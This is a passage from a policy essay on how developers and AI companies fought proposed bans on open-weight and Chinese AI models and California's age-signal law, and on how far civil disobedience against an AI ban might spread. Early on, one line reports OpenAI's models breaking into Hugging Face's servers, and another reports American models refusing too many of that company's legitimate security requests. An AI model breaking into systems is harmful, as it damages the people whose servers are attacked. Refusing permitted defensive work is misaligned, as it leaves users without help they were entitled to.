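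The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues against a prohibition, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability. In an example from the senators' letter, Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into its servers that July, because American models refused too many of its requests.

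The letter does not mention China, but its signatories defended distillation as a normal technique with a long tradition, two days after Kratsios had accused Moonshot of abusing it. Willison found this the only surprising passage in the letter. Their defence does not cover unlawful copying, so the signatories were not excusing whatever Moonshot had done. They were asking the government to punish specific misconduct without restricting the published model.

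### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic was the only leading American AI company that did not sign. Some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (27 July 2026) that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about terrorists, whom the ban would probably not cover, or about the Chinese military, which could train its models in secret.

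He wanted three other measures: tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that openness helps defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, so the letter's argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for pandemics.

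Anthropic's critics doubted its motives. They replied, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that distillation is standard practice, and that a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books was in a poor position to complain about copying. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers from getting what they wanted.

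Amodei opposed a ban, but compulsory testing could still prevent open-source developers from releasing some models, even if the rules never mentioned openness. He acknowledged that guardrails are very hard to apply to open weights. If a test required safeguards that users could not remove, a powerful open-weight model might fail where an equally capable closed model passed. Amodei answered that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research on making them safer. He also wanted to exempt less capable models entirely, which would spare most of what volunteers produce today.

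On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 had signed by early August, by Willison's count. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory was Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter against restricting open models. Someone can consistently support both letters, since slowing the largest training runs need not stop anyone from sharing existing models. But a campaign against bans on open weights plainly doesn't represent everyone who builds AI, and a limit on training might divide companies that were united in July.

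### What Washington did

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican and critic of China, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July. He proposed extending existing government bans on DeepSeek to other Chinese models and forbidding all federal contractors to use them (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He also wanted the United States to build up its own open models to compete with China's.

The only new restriction the administration is known to have imposed on Chinese models was narrower. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reported, but agencies may ask for exceptions. It does not apply to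 private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Farrell (2026) reported in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that the department warned DeepSeek's technology could track users and send sensitive data to China. This worry is serious for an app that runs on DeepSeek's servers, but weaker for weights that an agency has downloaded, because they can run on the agency's own machines without any connection to China. The order does not name Moonshot, whose model had started the dispute.

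By early December the government had apparently not stopped private companies or individuals from downloading Chinese weights, and Moonshot had released a successor to K3. The letters' influence on this outcome is hard to establish. The DeepSeek order is dated 24 July, the day the large companies published their letter, so officials must have settled on its narrow scope before that letter could have persuaded them. The Commerce Department had also considered a ban in 2025 and not imposed one, long before any of these campaigns. At most, the letters can have strengthened officials who already had doubts.

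### The two coalitions

| | SB 1047, 2024 | Chinese open-weight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government proposed | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | Reportedly, a ban on using Chinese models |
| Who would have lost most directly | A few large AI companies | Companies that already used the models |
| Who opposed it | Y Combinator, a16z, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Meta, Google, OpenAI | The same organisations, with Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 200 others |
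| Anthropic's position | Cautious support after amendments | Against a ban, but did not sign |
| Result | Veto | No general ban by early December |

Mostly the same organisations opposed both measures, but their arguments changed. In 2024 one founder asked the governor, "Who would you rather win, China or America?" Two years later Y Combinator asked Washington to keep Chinese models available. These positions can be consistent, since many opponents had worried all along that American companies would stop publishing good weights, and by 2026 they were getting such weights from China. The change suggests that they cared more about access to the models than about the patriotic argument for it.

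The second campaign was also more obviously commercial. Microsoft's list includes only organisations, so individual volunteers could not sign. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla signed, but Debian and the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, did not. By then, small companies also had professional lobbyists. The American Innovators Network, which calls itself an alliance of small start-ups, launched with Y Combinator and a16z as partners, and all three signed.

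### What the campaigns suggest about disobedience

The signatories to the July letter give more reason to expect that large companies would obey a ban they had opposed. Many of them, such as Amazon, Dell and Palantir, sell to the government. A government would enforce a ban through others, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code in 2022 without waiting to learn what the sanctions covered.

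The start-ups are harder to predict. If a large share of them really do build on Chinese models, some would be tempted to keep using them quietly. A company can fine-tune a downloaded model, rename it and run it on its own servers, and its customers might never find out. Such evasion would be hard to foresee from the start-ups' letter, since a company that planned to break the law would have no reason to tell the president. Investors would discourage it, because they usually have lawyers examine a company before they put money into it, and few would want to back one that was breaking the law.

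The campaigns may also have prevented some disobedience by succeeding. Nobody had to decide whether to obey SB 1047, and Americans who used Kimi K3 in the autumn of 2026 apparently broke no law. People who can still win by lawful means have little reason to risk prison. But if a ban passed despite a long campaign, some of its opponents might become more willing to break the law than they were in 2024 or 2026.

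But the coalition might be smaller by then. In 2024 and 2026, opponents faced officials who disagreed about a danger that many people considered speculative. A general ban on powerful models could probably pass only if fewer people doubted the danger, perhaps after a disaster. Some people who signed these letters would have seen the same evidence as the legislators and might no longer want to sign.

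## What developers did once a law had passed: age signals in operating systems, 2025 to 2026

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) is the closest recent test of how open-source developers react once a law has passed, although it is neither an AI law nor a ban. It requires operating systems to prompt users for their age. After the governor signed it in October 2025, some open-source projects prepared to comply, at least two barred Californians, one announced that it would break the law, and many said nothing. California then exempted open-source operating systems almost four months before the law was due to take effect.

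### What the law required

AB 1043 requires the operating system, the software such as Windows, Android or Linux that runs a device's other programs, to ask for the user's age. From 1 January 2027, anyone who sets up an account on a device must enter the age or birth date of the device's main user. Nobody checks an identity document, so a child can enter a false age. The operating system sorts the user into one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult) and sends the bracket to any app that requests it. Apps must request it when someone downloads and launches them, and must normally treat it as accurate. Makers of operating systems must also ask people who already own a device for this information by 1 July 2027.

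A violator owes fines of up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 per affected child for each intentional one, and only California's Attorney General can sue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026). A company that tries in good faith to comply is not liable for a wrong age signal.

The law covered open-source projects because it defined an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a general-purpose computer. That definition includes Apple and Google, but also a volunteer who assembles a version of Linux at home and has no idea who downloads it.

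Hardly anyone seems to have noticed this while the bill was before the legislature. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reported that Google and Meta supported the bill. When Governor Newsom signed it, he asked legislators to act in 2026 to fix problems raised by streaming services and video game developers, but he did not mention Linux. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) observed in March that the technology press had only recently begun to ask what "operating system" meant in the law.

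### How the projects reacted

The fullest list of reactions, from about April 2026, comes from Ageless Linux, a protest project that refuses to comply and so has a side in the dispute. Other sources support parts of the list. GamingOnLinux, a news site, had also reported comments from Ubuntu and Fedora developers, and GitHub confirms that some projects restricted access in Brazil, which has a similar law. Ageless Linux lists Red Hat, a large Linux company, as silent, but the computer maker System76 says people at Red Hat helped it look for improvements to a Colorado bill. "Silent" evidently means only that a project had made no public statement.

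Debian's developers had exchanged more than 30 messages about AB 1043 by 10 March, according to Ageless Linux. One contributor, Alex North-Keys, argued that anonymity protects children better than age checks do. Nobody had proposed a General Resolution, the formal vote by which Debian's members take a position. The law covered Debian's own code, but months after it passed the project was still only discussing it, and had until January 2027 to decide.

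Fedora's leader, Jef Spaleta, was exploring ways to comply. He thought that one new file, filled in when someone creates an account, might be enough, and that the age data could stay on the user's computer. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, consulted its lawyers. Its vice president of engineering, Jon Seager, said the company had "no concrete plans on how, or even whether, Ubuntu will change".

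Kicksecure and Whonix, two privacy-focused versions of Linux, had gone furthest in preparing to comply. Aaron Rainbolt, one of their developers, proposed a standard way for Linux programs to request a user's age bracket. Some Whonix users called this "a privacy disaster". Their anger is understandable, but a developer who expects age signals to come anyway might reasonably prefer to design them himself so that they reveal as little as possible.

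MidnightBSD, a small free operating system, changed its licence to forbid Californians to use it on desktop computers from 1 January 2027. It excluded Brazilians from 17 March 2026 and threatened to exclude residents of Colorado, Illinois and New York if their states passed similar bills. The project also drafted a way to comply, which would store the user's age in a file that only the computer's administrator could read. DB48X, a project that makes software for pocket calculators, said its software was "probably an operating system under these laws" and forbade people in California and Colorado to use it.

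These exclusions were an easy way to withdraw, because a developer can write one in a few minutes and does not have to stop anyone from downloading the program. But software whose licence shuts out Californians is no longer open source in the usual sense. It is also unclear whether a licence notice would protect a developer from fines if Californian children used the program anyway.

Projects can also withdraw from a country whose regulator did not intend to regulate them. Brazil's law on protecting children online became enforceable in March 2026, and some open-source projects cut off Brazilian users because they could not tell whether the law covered them. According to GitHub's *Why age assurance laws matter for developers*, the Brazilian regulator had chosen to start with app stores and proprietary operating systems, and its draft guidance indicated that free software should not have the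 same obligations. These projects withdrew before anyone told them to, as did the company that pulled its bitcoin wallet from American app stores in 2024.

Many others took no public position. Ageless Linux found no official statement from Arch Linux, openSUSE or Valve, whose handheld game console, the Steam Deck, runs a version of Linux and is popular with teenagers. Silence made sense in April, when the law was more than eight months from taking effect and might still change. But it is hard to interpret, because AB 1043 requires developers to add something, so a project that carried on as before would have been breaking the law from January without protesting or even deciding anything.

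### Ageless Linux

Ageless Linux is a copy of Debian with any age-checking parts removed. It's FOSS's *Ageless Linux Emerges to Protest OS-Level Age Verification Laws* quotes the project's declaration that it is in "full, knowing, and intentional noncompliance" with AB 1043. The declaration also cites the section of the Civil Code that the project refuses to obey.

The declaration seems designed to leave the Attorney General no excuse for ignoring the project. A small project would normally argue in court that it didn't count as an operating system provider, that no child used its software, or that it had misunderstood the law. Ageless Linux gave up the first defence by declaring that it met the Act's definition of an operating system. By using the word "intentional", it gave up the third and suggested that the higher fine of $7,500 per child would apply.

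To counter the remaining defence, it planned a $12 computer for schoolchildren that would meet every condition for the law to apply but would deliberately not ask for anyone's age. Giving the computer to 100 children in California would cost $1,200 in hardware and could bring fines of up to $750,000. The state would then have to either bankrupt people who gave computers to children or let an open violation stand.

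Ageless Linux's promise to break AB 1043 came closer to civil disobedience than any other reaction to the law, but nobody had broken it yet, because the duty to ask for an age would not begin until January 2027. Promising to break a law is much easier than breaking it, and some people who make such a promise back down when a prosecutor first writes to them. Nobody will find out whether Ageless Linux would have backed down, at least in California, because its software appears to qualify for the exemption that the state adopted in September.

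### Exemptions in Colorado and California

Colorado's Senate passed a similar bill, SB26-051, on 3 March 2026 with no exemption for open-source software. About a week later, Senator Matt Ball, one of the bill's authors, met Carl Richell, the head of System76, which sells computers with its own version of Linux. Richell wrote on social media that day that Ball had suggested exempting open-source software. Richell hoped to move quickly enough to influence California too, but he expected "an uphill battle".

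On 23 April a committee of the Colorado House added the exemption. GitHub reported that open-source developers and organisations took an active part in the hearing, and that committee members indicated they had not meant to regulate open-source operating systems. The committee then approved the bill by only 7 votes to 6, so the bill was much more controversial than the exemption. The final law also exempts code repositories such as GitHub and apps that people get from them for free. It takes effect on 1 July 2028.

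California made its change through AB 1856, a bill by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who had also written AB 1043. The bill's official history, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, doesn't support CyberInsider's (2026) report that she introduced it after Linux developers and the EFF raised concerns. On 11 February AB 1856 proposed only "nonsubstantive changes", which suggests that Wicks was using it as a placeholder for the fixes Newsom had requested. By April it dealt with streaming services and websites. It also exempted operating systems that had no account setup, which may have helped the calculators but not Debian. The open-source exemption first appeared in the version of 18 May, after the bill had gone through the Appropriations Committee, which Wicks chaired.

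| Date in 2026 | Colorado's SB26-051 | California's AB 1856 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Introduced | |
| 11 February | | Introduced without an exemption |
| 3 March | Passes the Senate without an exemption | |
| About 10 March | Richell meets Ball | |
| 21 April | | Committee analysis mentions no exemption |
| 23 April | House committee adds the exemption | |
| 18 May | | Exemption appears in the text |
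| 26 May | | Passes the Assembly, 68–1 |
| 3 June | Governor signs | |
| 26 and 27 August | | Passes the Senate, 40–0, and the Assembly again, 69–0 |
| 10 September | | Governor signs |

Some reports give the Senate vote as 39 to 0, the figure first entered in the official record. Newsom signed AB 1856 on 10 September, and it takes effect on 1 January, the same day as the AB 1043 duties it amends, so open-source projects that qualify for the exemption will never have had to obey those duties.

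Newsom still supported regulating the internet. The same day, he signed 12 bills on protecting children online, one of which amounts to a ban on social media for people under 16, as Liu and Alajaji wrote in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans* (2026).

### Whether defiance, lobbying or a drafting error explains the change

The exemption was easy to get because it corrected a drafting error. Legislators had written AB 1043 with phones and app stores in mind, and no legislator seems to have argued that California needed to regulate Debian. A Senate committee's long analysis of AB 1856 in June discussed streaming, browsers and privacy in detail but mentioned the open-source exemption only in a footnote, which suggests that the exemption met little opposition.

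Wicks's bill went through several versions between February and April without an exemption, so somebody still had to point out the error and suggest a solution. The timing and wording suggest that Richell and his allies did this. California's exemption came 25 days after the Colorado committee's vote, and both laws now describe the people they exempt as distributing software under "license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". Two legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently.

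Richell's account in System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation* is consistent with this. He says he wanted Colorado to set an example for California, and that his side exchanged draft language with lobbyists and open-source developers there. He has a business reason to advertise this success, but the shared wording is good evidence for his account. The EFF, which had opposed AB 1856 partly because of the harm to open-source developers, attributed the exemption to both its own objections and "public outrage".

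The best-known open-source organisations spoke out too late to have caused the exemption. According to Ageless Linux, neither the Open Source Initiative nor the Linux Foundation took a public position while AB 1043 was going through the legislature. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation*, a joint statement with the FreeBSD Foundation and two other groups, warned that such laws could shut down small projects. The four groups signed it on 27 May, nine days after the exemption appeared in the Californian bill.

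Defiance probably contributed little to California's exemption, at most giving the lobbyists some publicity. Ageless Linux made its declaration before the exemption, so it could have had some influence, and barring Californians from using a calculator is a memorable way to show that a definition is too broad. But Ball offered to exclude open source at a friendly meeting, not in response to a threat, and the official analyses don't mention any project that had refused to comply. That is only weak evidence, since they don't mention System76 either. The Attorney General also had no open violations to deal with, because the law was not yet in force.

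Timing may also have mattered, because legislators could treat the exemption as a technical correction when nobody had yet embarrassed the state by breaking the law. If Ageless Linux had been handing out its computers in Californian schools when Wicks amended her bill, the same exemption might have looked like giving in.

### How much the exemption covers

California's wording may exempt more than Linux. The law no longer treats anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" on open-source terms as an operating system provider. Microsoft and Google both distribute some open-source programs, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows and Android, according to Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026). A court would probably reject a reading that exempted the companies the law was mainly written to cover, but as of September neither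 a court nor the Attorney General had settled the question. The EFF raised the more ordinary question of how the law treats commercial products that contain an open-source operating system, possibly including the Steam Deck.

Colorado's law was drafted more carefully. To qualify under the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Age Attestation for Users of Computing Devices* (2026), the distributor must also let people install modified versions of the software without technical or contractual restrictions. Publishing its code would therefore not be enough to qualify a phone maker that blocked modified versions from its phones.

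The same mistake would do far more damage in an AI ban. If a ban exempted any company that "distributes a model" on such terms, OpenAI could argue that releasing gpt-oss-120B left it free to train any model, including ones it never intended to publish.

### What carries over to an AI ban

Open-source developers divided over how to respond to AB 1043. Some asked lawyers, wrote code, changed licences or lobbied, while others waited. The only project known to have openly promised to break the law had been set up for that purpose. An AI ban would probably divide developers at least as much, since many dislike AI and none need it to run a Linux project.

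The exemption also shows how a government can shrink the opposition to a law by giving its critics much less reason to fight it. According to Ageless Linux, Richell had written in an earlier blog post that he hoped age-signal laws would be repealed, and that any child could get around them by running a second, simulated computer and entering their age as 18. After the exemptions he advised other developers to send their legislators "constructive, educational feedback". He still thinks age signals are bad for privacy, and System76's own software will not include them, which the exemption allows. The EFF also still had reasons to dislike the law, but it dropped off the official list of opponents over the summer, after a Senate committee had removed browsers and websites from AB 1856 as the organisation had asked.

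Legislators who wrote an AI ban could make similar concessions to people it covered by accident. The Hawley bill's sponsors could exempt ordinary decision-support software without weakening the bill's purpose. A limit on training compute could exclude general-purpose libraries and small models, much as SB 1047's amendments excluded most people who fine-tune models. Developers who got such an exemption might well stop campaigning, even if they still thought the ban was wrong.

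Exempting powerful open-weight models from an AI ban would weaken it more than exempting Linux weakened California's law. Most children use devices that run software from Apple, Google or Microsoft, and the California law is already easy to evade. A child can avoid an age signal by installing Linux, but typing in a false birth date is much easier. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe could not allow so much evasion. If it exempted models such as Kimi K3, a developer could avoid the ban just by publishing the weights.

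One of the arguments that worked for operating systems would therefore fail for AI. GitHub told legislators that "source code, libraries, frameworks, models, and utilities" are building blocks for other developers, not finished products for consumers, so rules for app stores should not cover them. California's final text makes a similar distinction. This is sensible in a law about children's apps, since a file of model weights on a code-sharing site does not harm children, but a law about dangerous models would have to cover the building blocks because they are the source of the danger.

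The two kinds of law also differ in how people break them. A volunteer would have broken AB 1043 by leaving out a feature, which requires no courage and may not even feel like a choice. Someone who breaks a ban on publishing weights has to upload a forbidden file, and might go to prison instead of paying a civil fine. If California had not acted, passive disobedience would probably have been common in January 2027, because small projects are slow and short of lawyers. A government could infer very little from that about how many of the same people would commit a crime.

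## How far disobedience would spread and how much it would matter

If a few developers openly defied an AI ban, many others might join them or none might, and small differences between developers could determine which. The effect of the disobedience would depend on the ban's purpose. Thousands of people running old models at home would hardly affect a limit on training, but a ban meant to keep one model away from terrorists could fail because of a single copy.

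### Why one defier might lead to a hundred or to none

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

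Granovetter then raised one person's threshold from 1 to 2. Now the first rioter breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

If a share *r* of the group has joined, the share in the next round is *F(r)*, the proportion of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process stops when *F(r)* = *r*. In another example, Granovetter gave the 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. The average threshold hadn't changed, but enough people now had low thresholds to bring in nearly everyone else.

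Nobody seems to have measured how many others would have to defy an AI ban before a given developer joined them. Even so, the threshold model is a reason not to infer too much from past behaviour. Only Ageless Linux is known to have promised openly to break California's age-signal law, but the other projects may not have been content to obey. Some might have joined in if one or two more projects had defied the law first.

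Developers also give some people's actions more weight than others'. Granovetter describes someone who will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has, when 48 of 100 people have joined. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. The weighted share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Open-source developers often work closely with the same few people for years, so a respected maintainer might sway them more than hundreds of strangers. But friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in a crowd of 100 with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was one rioter, compared with 100 when there were no friendships.

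The cascade model depends on people seeing how many others have joined. They can see this if developers upload forbidden weights under their own names. Someone who evades the ban by secretly keeping an AI model doesn't encourage others to do the same. Evasion could still become very common, but through many separate decisions rather than a cascade.

### What 50 prosecutions a year could do

People wait for others to defy the ban partly because defiance is safer in a crowd. If prosecutors can bring 50 cases a year and pick open defiers at random, each defier's chance of prosecution in a year is 50% when 100 developers defy the ban and 0.5% when 10,000 do. (The figures in this part are illustrations, not estimates.)

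By the same arithmetic, a person's tolerance for risk determines how many defiers there must be before they join. If the government can handle 50 cases, someone who would accept a 5% risk will join once there are 1,000 defiers (50 ÷ 0.05), while someone who would accept only 1% will wait for 5,000. If the government doubles its capacity to 100 cases, both thresholds double.

This can produce two stable outcomes from the same people and the same law. Say that 60 developers would defy the ban at any risk and another 5,000 would join if the risk were below 5%. With 60 defiers the risk is 83%, so the 5,000 stay out. If all of them uploaded a model on the same day, the risk would be about 1%, and they would have little reason to stop. Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, describes this tipping in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). He compares it to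 a class that may behave well or badly all year with the same teacher, depending on chance events in the first days. He and Beau Kilmer showed that a temporary increase in enforcement can lower violations permanently, and that a government with more capacity to punish may end up punishing fewer people. A government that wanted its AI ban to hold would therefore do best to concentrate its prosecutors on the first few months.

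Prosecutors would probably go after the organisers, as they did with the developers of Tornado Cash, rather than choose people at random. The risk would then be very high for a few people and negligible for most. Prosecuting organisers is an efficient way to prevent a cascade, because it removes the people who would disobey even if few others did. It would do much less to stop people from quietly keeping a copy of the software.

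Developers' beliefs about the risk of punishment matter more than the actual risk. Tyler (2025), a social psychologist at Yale, explains that people respond to their own estimate of the chance of being caught and punished. Developers who assumed that everyone they knew had kept a forbidden model would feel safe, even if they were wrong. A visible ability to catch people would probably help the government more than long prison sentences. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. With few prosecutors and heavy penalties, the result may be what Kleiman called "random draconianism", which the Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* explains as harsh punishment for whoever happens to get caught, however dangerous they are.

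Most of this research is about ordinary crime. Developers may be more cautious than the people it covers, because a well-paid programmer has more to lose from a conviction than most burglars do. For example, ACINQ withdrew its bitcoin wallet before anyone had accused it of wrongdoing.

### How the design of a ban would change compliance

Legislators can raise each remaining offender's risk of prosecution without hiring more prosecutors if they narrow the ban so that fewer people break it. The table assumes 50 prosecutions under each of four invented bans.

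| Design of the ban | People or firms breaking it | Chance of prosecution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must give up every AI model | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| The same, with exemptions for research and small models | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| The same exemptions, plus an amnesty that half the remaining offenders accept | 1,000 | 5% |
| Only firms are liable | 100 | 50% |

Exemptions probably have the largest effect on how many people would disobey, because most hobbyists use small models and would have no reason to fight a law that left them alone. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they set the limit for private chips at 16 H100s partly so that regular people would not break the rules, since very few individuals own that many. Their draft also lets officials authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

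Any exemption could also give people a way around the ban. Rosenquist, in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, argues that a sweeping ban would do more harm than good and that people would easily get around a narrow one. He suggests restricting the models only in government, defence and critical infrastructure. Those organisations would mostly comply, because they are few and used to following security rules, but the restriction would not stop anyone else from using a dangerous model.

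Clear definitions help for a similar reason. A developer who can't tell whether a law covers her may abandon harmless work, or carry on and break the law unintentionally. Scher and colleagues admit that their own definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and should not cover spellcheckers, but they fear that a narrow one would encourage researchers to invent methods that fell just outside it. Their draft lets the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. This may be necessary if somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, but a training run that was legal when a developer planned it might be illegal by the time she started it.

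An amnesty would work better for chips than for weights, because someone who hands in a model's weights may have kept another copy. Peter Barnett, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" in *The Closing Window* (2026). He is mainly concerned with governments that don't trust each other, but the police would have the same difficulty with a hobbyist. An amnesty for weights would still give law-abiding people an easy way to comply. Even for chips, Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary surrender would be enough, because some owners would refuse and the rest would suspect one another of cheating.

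Whether penalties fall on individuals or firms matters most. Firms are easier to find than individuals and would probably comply sooner. A ban that punished only firms would create far fewer offenders and give individuals much less to protest about. But it would permit whatever individuals can do on their own, and how much they can do depends on the hardware they need.

### Running, fine-tuning and training

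In 2026, one person can run a good open-weight model but cannot train a leading one.

| Activity | Hardware it takes |
|---|---|
| Running gpt-oss-120B | One data-centre chip |
| Running Kimi K3 | At least 20 H100s to hold its weights |
| Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million fragments of text | Eight H100s for an hour and a half at full speed, and in practice several hours |
| Training a leading model | 10,000 to 100,000 chips |

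The last row is Barnett's estimate. He adds that a few chips can then run the finished model, which is why he wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. If someone published such a model and it could run on a small, unmonitored cluster, he writes, it might be effectively impossible to stop people from running it.

Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very probably fit on a private cluster that the MIRI draft allows, but the largest open models are now a partial exception. The draft limits the memory of these clusters as well as their speed, and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. Holding them all in the chips' memory would take about $600,000 worth of H100s at 2025 prices and would exceed the limit. People could still run a large model on less hardware if they accepted slower or worse answers,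 and smaller models would fit within the limit.

Fine-tuning a model is almost as hard to police as running one, because it takes little hardware or time. But it usually can't turn a weak model into a leading one, so secretly fine-tuning a forbidden model is a serious problem only if the model was already close to dangerous.

Volunteers who wanted to train a stronger model would have to pool their computers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models of the time, such as Grok 4. The scale of such projects had been growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. Even at those rates, catching up would take five and a half years, so Epoch AI thought it unlikely to happen this decade.

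However, the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is much lower than the frontier. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was performing about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, and at that speed it would reach the limit in 13 days. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, was nearly three times as fast at its peak and could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

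Folding@home's volunteers lent their computers to a legal project with a good cause. An illegal network for training AI models would have to recruit strangers, any of whom might be a police officer, and each would have to keep machines running for weeks. It would therefore depend on a cascade like the one in Granovetter's riot model, in which each person joins once enough others have, and it could collapse after a few arrests. One person can run a model without anyone else's help, so a ban on training would probably hold up much better than a ban on possession.

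These differences determine which bans could survive widespread defiance. The MIRI plan is meant to prevent superintelligence, and it allows people to run existing models. Ten thousand hobbyists who kept forbidden models would not defeat it unless those models could do AI research themselves. The Hawley bill is meant to separate two economies, so it could succeed even if students disobeyed, as long as large companies complied. But if a government banned a model because it could help someone start a pandemic, 99% compliance might not be enough, because the remaining 1% would probably be harmless enthusiasts whose copies could still reach someone dangerous.

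Stout suggests that leading open-weight models may trail closed ones by only a few quarters. If so, a government that discovered a dangerous ability in a closed model might have less than a year to act before someone published an open model with the same ability.

### Banning company use without stopping private copies

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about AI, argues that a ban would have a real effect even if individuals kept their copies of unapproved models, as long as it barred companies from hosting or using them. Most people and businesses use AI through a service that somebody else runs, and few would set up their own servers to replace it.

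Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* defends bans by comparing them to gun control. It argues that many countries have banned guns and become safer, despite opponents' warnings that only outlaws would have them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI software, unlike a gun, can be copied in minutes. Copyright, which the essay also mentions, is a better parallel. Decades of enforcement have not stopped people from copying films, but large companies don't openly build their businesses on pirated ones.

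Critics reply that nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. In Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls it "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models, because their weights are freely available online. The article reports that Chinese models handled 45% to 46% of the business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. It also reports that companies including Coinbase, Uber and Airbnb had adopted Chinese open-weight models.

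Chan is right about the files, but the evidence on business use supports Mollick. A request sent through OpenRouter runs on a company's server, and a government can order an American company to stop handling it. Congressional committees had already begun to investigate Airbnb and the programming company Cursor for using Chinese AI, so large users are not hard to identify. Losing access to Chinese AI would also raise their costs. According to the same article, Chinese services could cost around $0.18 per million tokens (fragments of text), while comparable American models cost roughly $4.

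A ban on company use could also reduce the supply of new open models. A firm that publishes weights usually hopes to earn money from related services, and it would earn less if American businesses could not buy those services. Chinese firms could still sell to the rest of the world, so the effect might be modest unless other countries joined the ban.

Mollick's argument is strong for bans with economic aims and fairly strong for bans meant to slow AI development. It is much weaker for bans against misuse. A private copy becomes less attractive as better models appear, but a copy that could help somebody make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036.

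### What a sixfold yearly improvement would do

Disobedience that is harmless when a ban begins may not stay harmless, because training keeps getting more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

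*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation had the same training methods. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

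At a sixfold reduction each year, the number of operations a model takes would fall by a factor of 216 over three years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most the MIRI draft would allow, would then take about 4.6 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft would require any notice or inspection.

The estimate is very uncertain. Central figures ranged from fourfold to twentyfold across the Llama generations, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows what some of these rates would mean for a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now, if its makers had the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would let people keep.

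| Yearly improvement | Reduction after three years | Operations then needed | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
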